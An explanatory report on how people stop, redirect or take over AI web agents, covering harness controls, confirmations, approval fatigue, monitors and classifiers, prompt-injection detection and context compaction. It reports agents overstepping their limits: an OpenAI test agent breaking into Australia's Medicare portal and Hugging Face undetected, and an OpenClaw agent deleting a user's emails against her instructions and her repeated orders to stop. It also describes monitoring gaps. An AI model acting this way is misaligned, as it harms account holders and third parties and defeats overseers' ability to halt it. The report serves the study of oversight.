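# How people interrupt, take over and shut down AI agents that act on external websites

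## AI agents on external websites and the ways a person can intervene

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. A web agent acts on websites by opening pages, clicking, filling in forms, sending messages and making payments, often inside accounts that belong to the person who set the task. OpenAI released a web agent, Operator, to its Pro subscribers in the United States in January 2025. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent with its own browser that works from screenshots and acts by typing, clicking and scrolling. Google has since built a similar feature, auto browse, into Chrome. In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

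Most of the sites these agents visit are external services, run by someone other than the user or the agent's developer. A person who wants to stop such an agent has to deal with both the agent and any changes it has already made on those sites.

### How a web agent works

A model by itself can only produce text or structured requests such as "click at this point". The harness, the software around the model, turns those requests into real clicks. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available actions (seventeen in this case, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling). The model replies with one or more requests. The harness carries them out and sends back a screenshot, which the model uses to produce the next request. The cycle ends when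 the model replies without requesting an action, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds (ten in Anthropic's sample code). A run is one execution of a task, from the instruction to its end.

The model acts on a website only through the harness, which carries out its requests. If the harness stops carrying them out, the agent can do nothing more, whatever the model requests next. Every dependable stop relies on this. Just asking the model to stop is less dependable, because the harness will still carry out any further requests it makes.

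A single round can include many actions, though. Claude often returns a short sequence of actions in one reply, which may be enough to complete a multistep action, so Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential steps to check before each action. OpenAI's developer guide recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write a small program, with loops and conditions if needed, for the harness to run. A person who pauses the agent between steps may therefore be pausing it between batches of many clicks. According to the same guide, the conversation with the model and the browser session have separate state, so continuing the conversation does not bring back a lost browser or login. For someone trying to stop an agent, it matters more that ending the conversation does not by itself close the browser or log anyone out.

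Some products run the browser on the user's own device, while others can run it on a remote computer. 9to5Google (2026) reported that auto browse clicks on the user's device while the model runs in the cloud. Claude in Chrome is an extension in the user's browser, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* notes that background work continues only while Chrome is open. Closing the laptop is a crude way to stop local agents like these. ChatGPT Work can instead use a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says this browser keeps working after the user closes the laptop or turns off the phone, and pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

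The last part is access to accounts, which an agent needs for most of what it does on a travel site or in a mailbox. After the account holder signs in with a password, the site stores a cookie in the browser and starts a logged-in session, in which it treats every request that carries the cookie as coming from the account holder. Connected apps, such as a mail account linked to an assistant, typically use a token, a string that the service issues so that software can act in the account without the password.

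Providers try to keep passwords away from the model. OpenAI has the user type them into a secure form that passes them straight to the remote browser, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that the browser's password manager signs in without sharing the password with Gemini. Developers who build their own agents may instead give the model a username and password, and Anthropic's guide explains how to put them in the prompt. Even an agent that has never seen the password can do anything the open session permits. In OpenAI's cloud browser, the session stays open after the task ends, until it expires or the user clears it. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* also warns that the agent may act on a service like Gmail through its browser even when the user has disconnected the Gmail app.

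### The hotel booking

This report uses one example throughout. An office manager has used a travel site to book a hotel room for a guest for 300 dollars. The guest's plans change, and the manager tells an agent to cancel the booking, book other dates and email the guest.

The task has three external effects (changes the agent causes on someone else's system): a cancellation, a new paid booking and an email. Each has a commit point, the moment after which the agent's side can no longer withdraw the action by itself. The cancellation reaches its commit point when the travel site accepts the confirming click. Until then the agent has only read pages and filled in fields, so stopping it loses only time.

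Many products place an approval gate just before such moments, and the harness holds the action until a person approves or rejects it. OpenAI designed its cloud browser to ask for confirmation before a booking or a payment. Google's agent in Chrome may ask the user to take over and finalise the transaction themselves. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the agent's prohibited actions. None of these rules explicitly includes cancelling a booking, which is the first step of the hotel task. A cancellation is not a purchase, and whether it counts as "hard to reverse" depends on a refund policy that the model may not have read. Gates can also fail, and Google warns that its agent may mistakenly complete a purchase without the user's permission.

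### Who can stop it

Five parties have some hold on the hotel run.

| Party | What it can see | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| User (the office manager) | The chat, the reported progress and, where the product shows it, the live browser | The instruction, the approvals, the stop and takeover buttons, the user's own logins |
| Deploying organisation (the manager's employer) | Its settings and, in some set-ups, live or recorded browser sessions | Whether staff may use the agent, which sites it may open, the company's own accounts |
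| Agent provider (the company that offers the agent) | The instruction, the model's requests and, with a cloud browser, the session | The harness and, with a cloud browser, the machine it runs on and its cookies |
| Model provider (the company that runs the model) | The text and screenshots that the harness sends | Whether the model answers |
| External service (the travel site; for the email, the mail service) | The requests that reach it through the account | The booking, the refund, the account, and whether to admit the agent |

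One company often has several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is both agent provider and model provider for ChatGPT Work. Some roles can also be absent, as when a private person books a holiday and there is no deploying organisation. When a company builds its own agent on someone else's model, it becomes the agent provider, and the model provider sees less of what the agent does. Anthropic explains that in this arrangement the developer's environment stores the screenshots and keystrokes, while Anthropic processes the images and action requests as they arrive. Anthropic could refuse the next request, leaving the agent without a next action, but the browser would stay open and signed in on the developer's machine.

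The employer's powers can override the manager's. Anthropic explains that administrators of the business versions of Claude in Chrome can block a site regardless of the permissions the user has given. An employer that rents agent browsers from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, can go further. *Live view and session replay (console)* describes a live picture of the session and a record of the web requests and responses, and AWS's quick-start guide describes controls to take over from the automation or end the session. The agent provider may also have automatic controls. In 2025, Operator ran a second model that watched for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task.

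The external service has the most control over the booking but the least information about the run. It does not receive the manager's instruction, nor is it notified when the manager presses Stop unless somebody sends word. It may not even be able to detect that an agent is at work. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signed its web requests so that a site could check where they came from, according to the AI Agent Index entry *ChatGPT Agent*. An agent that runs in the user's own browser with the user's cookies can be much harder to distinguish from the user. A site that does recognise agent traffic may block it, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is ultimately each website's decision.

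Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* observes that some agents pause for approval before each action while others run whole workflows unsupervised, and that the developer, the deployer or the end user may choose the level of supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of agent risk in general, concluding that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure. Being able to stop an agent is also different from having the legal authority to order a stop.

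### The kinds of intervention

Suppose the agent has signed in to the travel site and opened the booking when the guest calls to say the old dates may be fine after all.

The manager's mildest option is to interrupt the agent, which makes the run pause or take in new input before it has finished. The browser stays on the booking page while she talks to the guest, and the run can continue from there afterwards. If the guest decides to keep the old dates, the manager can redirect the agent by changing its goal or limits while the run continues. For example, she can tell it to leave the booking alone and just email the guest to confirm it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) promised that users could interrupt at any point to clarify, steer or change the task without losing earlier progress. Unlike a pause in the harness, a redirect works only if the model follows it, because the new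 instruction reaches the model as more text.

Halting an agent means ending its run from the harness or the machine, regardless of what the model would do next. In Chrome, the manager clicks Stop or closes the tab in which the agent is working. The agent then sends no more clicks, although one already sent may still take effect. A halt covers only the run in front of her. It does not cover a sub-agent (a second agent working under the first) that the agent may have started to compare prices for the new dates, or a task she may have scheduled to check every morning whether the guest has replied. Shutdown means halting the run together with its sub-agents and scheduled restarts. Scheduled tasks are an ordinary feature of these products, and Google warns that if one runs while the user is offline, the user may not be able to stop it from completing something unintended.

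Revocation withdraws the credentials, sessions or network access through which the agent acts. The manager, her employer or the travel site can do this, for instance by clearing the travel site's cookies from the remote browser. The run may continue, but its next page will be a sign-in form. It is easier to overlook that halting the agent without revoking its access leaves the session open for the next task. Revoking access on the travel site also doesn't stop the email, which goes out through a different account.

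In a takeover, the manager operates the agent's browser herself while the agent is paused. She reads the cancellation terms, picks the room, and then either hands the browser back or finishes alone. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between interruption, which pauses or stops the agent's activity, and takeover, which gives the user direct control of the task environment or of steps in the workflow. Product help pages make this distinction less clear. Google lists "Stop response" and "Take control" as two ways to stop its agent, but a user who takes control can resume the task with a tap.

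In escalation, the agent or its harness initiates the intervention by passing a decision or a blocked task to a person. For example, the travel site requires a security code sent to the manager's phone, or the page shows a cancellation fee that her instruction did not cover, and the run pauses until she responds. Because she intervenes only when prompted, escalation gives no protection against an error that neither the agent nor its harness has detected.

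Fallback is a way to get the task done without the agent. The manager opens the travel site in her own browser or phones the hotel. OpenAI recommends switching to a local browser when a website blocks its cloud browser. To do this, she needs her own login and must know how far the agent got. If she rebooks without checking, the guest may end up with two rooms.

### Why someone else's system makes stopping harder

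On her own computer, the manager controls both the program and the things it changes. If an agent starts renaming the wrong files, she can kill the process, check the folder and restore the names from a backup. She doesn't need anyone's permission, and she can see the actual state of the files on the disk.

With the hotel task she can end the process just as easily, but the booking is a record in the travel site's database, the payment has gone through a card network and the email is in the guest's inbox. Ending the run doesn't change any of these. To undo the cancellation she has to make a new request, which the travel site will handle under its own rules, at the current price, if the room is still free. She will get the 300 dollars back if the refund terms allow it, but no one can recall an email that the guest has already read.

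She also learns the state of the booking second-hand. The agent's log records what the harness sent and what the screen showed afterwards, and Anthropic cautions that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking. OpenAI likewise tells developers to check the actual outcome rather than rely on the model's final answer. After a stop, the only reliable account of the booking is therefore the travel site's own, and she needs a working login to read it. If she changed the password to revoke the agent's access, she will need the new one.

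Stopping an agent can also leave a task half finished. A bank's database can treat a transfer as a single unit, so that either both accounts change or neither does. No such mechanism links a travel site to a mail service, or even the cancellation of one booking to the purchase of another. Stopping the agent after it cancels the old booking but before it makes the new one leaves the guest without a room, and the manager might have done better to let it finish. If the agent had booked the new dates first, a stop halfway would have left two bookings and a second charge on the card, but the guest would still have had a room.

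## Watching an agent and noticing trouble in time

A stop prevents an external effect only if it arrives before the commit point, so anyone supervising a run is working against a clock. Noticing the trouble, deciding what to do and delivering the stop must together take less time than the agent needs to get from the first visible sign of trouble to the commit point:

time to notice + time to decide + time to deliver the stop < time to the commit point

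The time available to intervene is measured from the first visible sign of a mistake, because nobody can react to a mistake before it shows. If the mistake becomes visible only after the commit point, that time is zero, and watching more closely doesn't help.

### What an agent can do between two glances

Suppose the agent in the hotel example acts once every 5 seconds. The office manager, busy with other work, glances at it every 60 seconds and needs 10 seconds to decide and click Stop. In the worst case, trouble appears just after she looks away. The agent then runs for another 70 seconds and can take up to 14 actions before it stops. If trouble is equally likely to appear at any moment, her average delay is 40 seconds, or 8 actions.

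Cancelling a booking takes only a few actions. Suppose a guest has two bookings and the agent opens the wrong one. The wrong dates are now on the screen, and the agent needs three more actions: press "Cancel", choose a reason and confirm. These take 15 seconds in total, and the manager needs 10 seconds to react, so she can stop the agent only if she looks during the first 5. If she glances at the screen once a minute, the chance of that is 5 in 60, or about 8%. To be sure of catching the error, she would have to look every 5 seconds, and the agent would then save her little effort.

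The problem is worse if the agent sends its clicks in batches. If the three actions take 3 seconds in total, she can't react in time even if she never looks away. The calculation also assumes that she recognises the wrong booking as soon as she sees it, which is optimistic if she made it weeks ago.

A person watching an agent can do little about her own reaction time. A product can help by pausing the agent at the commit point until she answers, refusing to run it while she is away, or using software to detect trouble.

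### Confirmations before consequential actions

When an agent has to ask for confirmation, it prepares the action and then waits for as long as the person needs, provided that the harness holds the action until they answer. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published with the company's first web agent, lists financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events among the actions that call for this safeguard. In one of its examples, Operator has selected all the emails under a mailbox label and asks whether to delete them.

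OpenAI first measured how often the agent went wrong with no safeguards. It ran the model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed 8 of them within a few minutes. The other 5 were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email sent to the wrong recipient, two mistaken bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. With only 100 prompts, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%.

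A second test covered 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. When a task needed a confirmation, the model asked for one 92% of the time on average. OpenAI credits confirmations with reducing the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but does not show the calculation. If that figure rests on how often the model asked, it holds only if users catch every error they are asked about. The medication reminder gives good reason to doubt that they do, because a prompt to set it for Thursday prevents the error only if the user notices that it should have been Tuesday.

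Besides using confirmations, OpenAI had Operator refuse some high-risk tasks outright, including banking transactions. The model refused such tasks in 94% of cases on a synthetic test set.

The current browser agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have special rules for purchases, as described earlier. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, was far stricter and by default asked before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

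### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks before every action gives people the most control only if they read the fiftieth prompt as carefully as the first. Each prompt is then another chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect, and an unnecessary one takes only a click to answer.

Claude Code users accept nearly all the commands they are asked to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Most commands are routine. If only 3 in 100 deserve a refusal, a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97%, so these figures alone do not show that users are careless.

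An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

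Anthropic commissioned this study and used it to promote an automatic alternative to the prompts. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so they may have clicked more freely than they would at home. But the low stakes do not easily explain the decline within sessions, because they were just as low at the start. Willison (2026), a software developer who wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, nonetheless agrees that confirmation fatigue is real.

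Frequent prompts also drive people to turn them off, which may leave some users with no prompts at all. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode.

If Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, and users refused bad actions as rarely as the testers did, confirmations would stop only about one error in eight. The share would probably be higher in the hotel task, because the manager knows the guest and the dates, and a question about cancelling a room is easier to judge than a shell command.

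That is also the best response to the evidence on fatigue, because the agent asks less often and asks about things a person can judge. The hotel task may take forty clicks, but only three of them have external effects. A prompt that reads "Cancel the room for 12 to 14 May, no refund?" gives the manager something to check, unlike one that reads "Allow click on Continue?"

Some of Anthropic's data supports this. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans. But a rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous, since the user may prefer another approach. Approving a plan also can't replace the later prompt, because the agent may write the plan before it has seen the refund terms.

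Prompting people less often is unlikely to be enough, because the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six even early in their sessions. Neither the plan figures nor the tester study comes from an experiment that varied the number or wording of prompts, so it is plausible that fewer, better prompts would help, but this is an inference.

### Watching instead of approving

People who use an agent a lot seem to approve less and interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses whole sessions from one product, Claude Code, and nearly a million individual actions by many different agents from the company's public API, through which other developers use its models. The researchers could not link the API actions into sessions.

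In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. The numbers are also consistent with other explanations. Manual approval was the default, so some of the shift may just be people changing a setting they disliked. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. And users who reached 750 sessions presumably trusted the product more than those who gave up after ten.

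The study also doesn't show whether the interruptions came in time. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 of them by reason, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing damage was not a separate category, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and someone who glanced at the agent once a minute would miss a quarter of turns that long.

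These rates may not apply directly to web agents, because they come from one company's product and almost entirely from programming, where people can test the work before they release it. A user can't test a hotel cancellation before it takes effect. Anthropic itself cautions that the shift towards watching may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

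The API data covers more kinds of work but is less certain. About 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These shares are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. If that is even roughly right, a product could request confirmation for every irreversible action without interrupting the user often. But it would first have to identify those actions, and it might miss the hotel cancellation.

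Watch mode in OpenAI's Operator was meant to ensure that someone was watching. On certain sites where mistakes could be serious, such as email services, the agent paused when the user became inactive or left the page. It then showed a message with two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

Watch mode removes the 60-second gap between glances in the earlier calculation, but not the 10-second reaction time. With the wrong booking on the screen, the manager would have 5 seconds to spare if she was looking. Watch mode cannot ensure that she is, because it responds to her activity rather than her attention. OpenAI's description of the feature includes no test results. Watch mode also removes much of the reason for using an agent, which is to free the user to do something else. OpenAI's newer cloud browser keeps working after the user has closed the laptop and relies on confirmations to bring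 the user back.

### Monitors that pause a run

Software can monitor every step, even when a person would get bored. Operator's monitor looked for prompt injection, text on a web page or in an email meant to make the agent do something its user does not want. When it detected a possible attack on the screen, it paused the run and warned the user.

On a test set of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions (in which testers deliberately try to break a system), the monitor caught 99% and missed one borderline case, which did not fool Operator anyway. OpenAI also reports that the monitor's detection rate rose from 79% to 99% in one day after testers had found new attacks. The increase shows how quickly OpenAI could update the monitor, but also how much the detection rate depends on which attacks OpenAI already knew about.

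The monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If a new screen appeared every 5 seconds, the monitor would raise a false alarm roughly every 25 minutes. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, the user would see about 34 false warnings for each genuine one. With that many false warnings, the user might well treat the genuine one like the others.

Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks potentially harmful actions before the harness carries them out. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's requested actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence it. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a second stage reasons more carefully about any action the first one flags.

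The default rules cover actions that destroy data, send it outside, weaken security or affect other people's work. One example in Anthropic's account resembles the hotel problem. A user asked the agent to cancel "my job", meaning a computing task, and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block this because the job could have belonged to someone else.

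After a block, the agent gets the refusal back with an instruction to find a safer way, normally without involving a person. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the harness stops the model and hands over to the user. If the agent is running without an interface for asking anyone, the harness ends the process instead.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

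In the tester study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053), far more than the people did. It caught 800 that a tester had approved and missed only 6 that a tester had refused, so adding the human reviewers would have raised the total only to 943. However, these commands were clearly dangerous, the kind a classifier is suited to catch. If the agent cancels the wrong one of two ordinary bookings, the manager may be the only one who can recognize the mistake.

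Data from real use also supports the automatic check, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may account for part of the gap.

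Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run a prompt injection test that used a browser and other tools. None of 720 attacks succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even with the permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a malicious software package instructs the agent to fetch and run a second one that steals data. He also points out that the 89% result leaves 11% of dangerous commands unblocked.

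Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans starting in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps on those plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A check of this kind comes in time because the action waits for its result. If a monitor only raises an alarm, the agent keeps working while someone sees the alarm, decides what to do and stops the agent if necessary.

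### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI test agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI took weeks to notice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, as saying that the break-in happened "during internal training and evaluation". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* describes the model as unreleased.

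*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it ran without the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian government body. At around 4 or 5 am Australian eastern time on 19 June, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

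According to OpenAI's later email to the Australian government, the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. The Straits Times reports that the company was reviewing its training incidents because its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Monitoring had failed in that case too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that no alert reached the researchers running the test, and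 that the company learned of the breach a week later.

OpenAI took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and only then began to investigate. The agency's own defences had not stopped the agent or prompted an investigation in the 83 days before the email.

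No person could have watched billions of runs, so confirmations or a watch mode would have been impractical. Only automatic monitoring could have caught the agent while it was still at work. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI has since added such monitoring. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he describes real-time monitoring of models in training, with an alarm that goes off if they interact with the internet in a way they are not meant to. He said this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

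That is far quicker than 83 days, if OpenAI's account is right. But the alarm did not prevent the hack in New South Wales. To prevent it, the alarm would have had to pause the run, or alert someone who could, before the agent got in.

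## Telling a running agent to change course or stop

When an agent goes wrong, the obvious response is to type "stop" into the chat where the task began. Suppose the office manager sees the agent open the wrong booking and writes "Stop, that's the wrong one". Her message saves the booking only if four things are true:

1. The message reaches the run that is in progress.
2. The model reads it before the next harmful action.
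3. The model understands what the message rules out.
4. The model does what the message asks.

If each of these held 95% of the time, independently of the others, nearly one message in five would still fail. She also couldn't tell from her screen what had gone wrong, because the agent would carry on whichever one failed.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and kept going after she told it three times to stop. Yue was running the agent on a Mac mini and instructing it from her phone.

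Willison reproduced a user's posts and described her screenshots. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

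Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She later called it a rookie mistake and told a commenter she had become overconfident because the same workflow had worked on a toy inbox for weeks. PC Gamer, which quotes that reply, also raised the possibility that none of this was real. The evidence for the episode comes almost entirely from Yue's own posts.

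### The lost instruction

Yue blames compaction, in which the harness has a model summarise the run so far and then continues from the summary. This happens when a run gets close to the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and had access to a mailbox, with an order not to act until told to. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the harness compacted it into a summary. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so in 30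 of them afterwards. The summary kept the order to wait in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the other 75.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same effect in most of seven other models. Each agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that broke it. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was in view. After compaction, the violation rate rose to 30% overall, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models. To check that the missing rule, rather than the length of the conversation, caused the violations, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule. The model then broke the rule 60% of the time, but never did so when the rule was restored to the same summary. However, Chen set the summaries to be very short, which makes them more likely to omit a rule.

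Compaction tends to keep the goal and the progress so far, because its purpose is to let the task continue. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. An instruction like "wait for me" is therefore more likely to be lost than a goal like "clear out the inbox".

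Yue's explanation is therefore plausible, although only the summary from her own run could confirm it. The agent's answers afterwards don't help much. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," but her question had repeated the instruction. It also promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but a later compaction could drop that promise too.

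An agent is more likely to keep following a rule that is stored where compaction doesn't alter it. In Chen's tests with three of the models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions that the harness preserves. When the user gave the rule in conversation instead, the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to pick out such conditions and append them to the summary. This preserved over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. An approval gate in the harness would have paused Yue's deletions regardless of what the summary left out.

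### Why the stop messages failed

Compaction may explain why the agent began deleting, but Yue sent her orders to stop after the deleting had begun. Those orders more likely failed because of how the harness handled messages that arrived while the agent was busy.

Some software discards messages that arrive while the agent is busy. Chat SDK, a toolkit for building chatbots, does this by default, so a bot that is still handling an earlier message won't receive a user's "stop" unless the developer has changed that setting.

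OpenClaw normally keeps the message, and what happens next depends on which of four modes is set, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*:

| Mode | What happens to a message sent during a run |
|---|---|
| Steer | The model receives it before its next decision, where the software allows this |
| Followup | It waits for the run to end and then starts a new one |
| Collect | It waits for the run to end, and OpenClaw merges it with other waiting messages where it can |
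| Interrupt | OpenClaw ends the run and starts on the new message |

Steer became the default only on 29 April 2026, according to realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026), a third-party summary of the release. In February the default was apparently collect. If Yue had left it unchanged, her messages were held until the end of the run she wanted to stop. The screenshots can't confirm this, because her phone would have shown the same thing if the agent had read her messages and ignored them.

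The current default would have only partly helped. Suppose the model requests five deletions to be run one after another. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness starts the first without checking for new messages and lets it finish. It then checks, finds the user's message, skips the other four deletions and shows the message to the model. If the model requests all five in parallel, all five run. If it requests one command that loops through the whole inbox, as the comment in Yue's screenshot suggests, the harness treats the loop as a single action and doesn't show the model the message until the loop finishes. A "Send now" link in OpenClaw's control panel can interrupt some kinds of running commands, but not all.

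OpenClaw's harness can also end a run without consulting the model, if a message consists of exactly one of certain phrases. Readers told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She had written "stop" twice, both times with other words in the message.

In version 2026.2.24, released right after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of phrases. Two of Yue's three orders would now end a run. "Stop don't do anything" probably still wouldn't, because the match has to be exact. Exact matching keeps a message like "stop at the third result" from ending the run. But if a frightened user adds a few words of explanation to a working stop command, the model may receive it as ordinary text.

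The chat box accepts both messages to the model and commands to the harness, and doesn't show which is which. OpenClaw warns that asking the agent to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the run has stopped, whereas a recognised stop command reports the outcome. Anyone who relies on an agent should learn its exact stop command and try it on a harmless task first.

Other products offer similar choices. Replit sends a new message to the work in progress by default, but users can save it for later (*Steer or queue follow-up messages*). The wait to correct an agent is also getting shorter in some cases. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), users on supported connections can correct GPT-6 Astra before it finishes its response.

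### Whether the agent takes in the change

Suppose the message arrives in time. The manager has asked the agent to rebook the guest for 12 May, and while it is filling in the form she writes "Sorry, make that the 14th". The agent now has to change its plan and correct whatever it has already entered on the page.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a test of how web agents respond when a user changes an instruction partway through a task. It uses 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. For each task, a model wrote a faulty first instruction and a later message correcting it. The message added a missing detail (an addition), corrected an error (a revision) or removed an unnecessary condition (a retraction). The researchers first let the agent work on the faulty instruction and counted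 its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models. On the addition tasks it succeeded about 50% of the time within 10 further actions, and about 55% within 30. Within 30 actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 44%, and the three open-weight models reached between 23% and 30%. Agents that hadn't adapted within the first 10 actions rarely did so later.

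The message seldom did harm. In Opus's addition runs, it turned 70 failures into successes and only 1 success into a failure. Another 73 tasks failed with or without it. The researchers did not run the agents with the complete instruction from the start, so some of those tasks may have been too hard anyway. The 45% failure rate may therefore overstate how often Opus failed to incorporate the message.

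In one failed run they describe, an agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user changed the starting point. The agent didn't update the "From" field and reported times for the old route. On the travel site, the same agent might tell the manager that it had switched the hotel booking to the 14th while the form still said the 12th, so she should check the form before she approves the booking.

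InterruptBench tests whether agents can use new information, but it contains no orders to stop. Its harness always delivers the message between two actions, which Yue's harness evidently did not do. The models it tested date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

An order to stop is easier to follow in that the agent doesn't need a new plan, but "stop" can be ambiguous. It could mean dropping the next click, giving up on one booking or ending the whole task. "Do not do that" is worse because "that" may refer to something else by the time the agent reads it. If the manager can't use a stop button, a safer message is "Do not cancel any booking. Do nothing more until I reply."

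### Why an agent might accept being stopped

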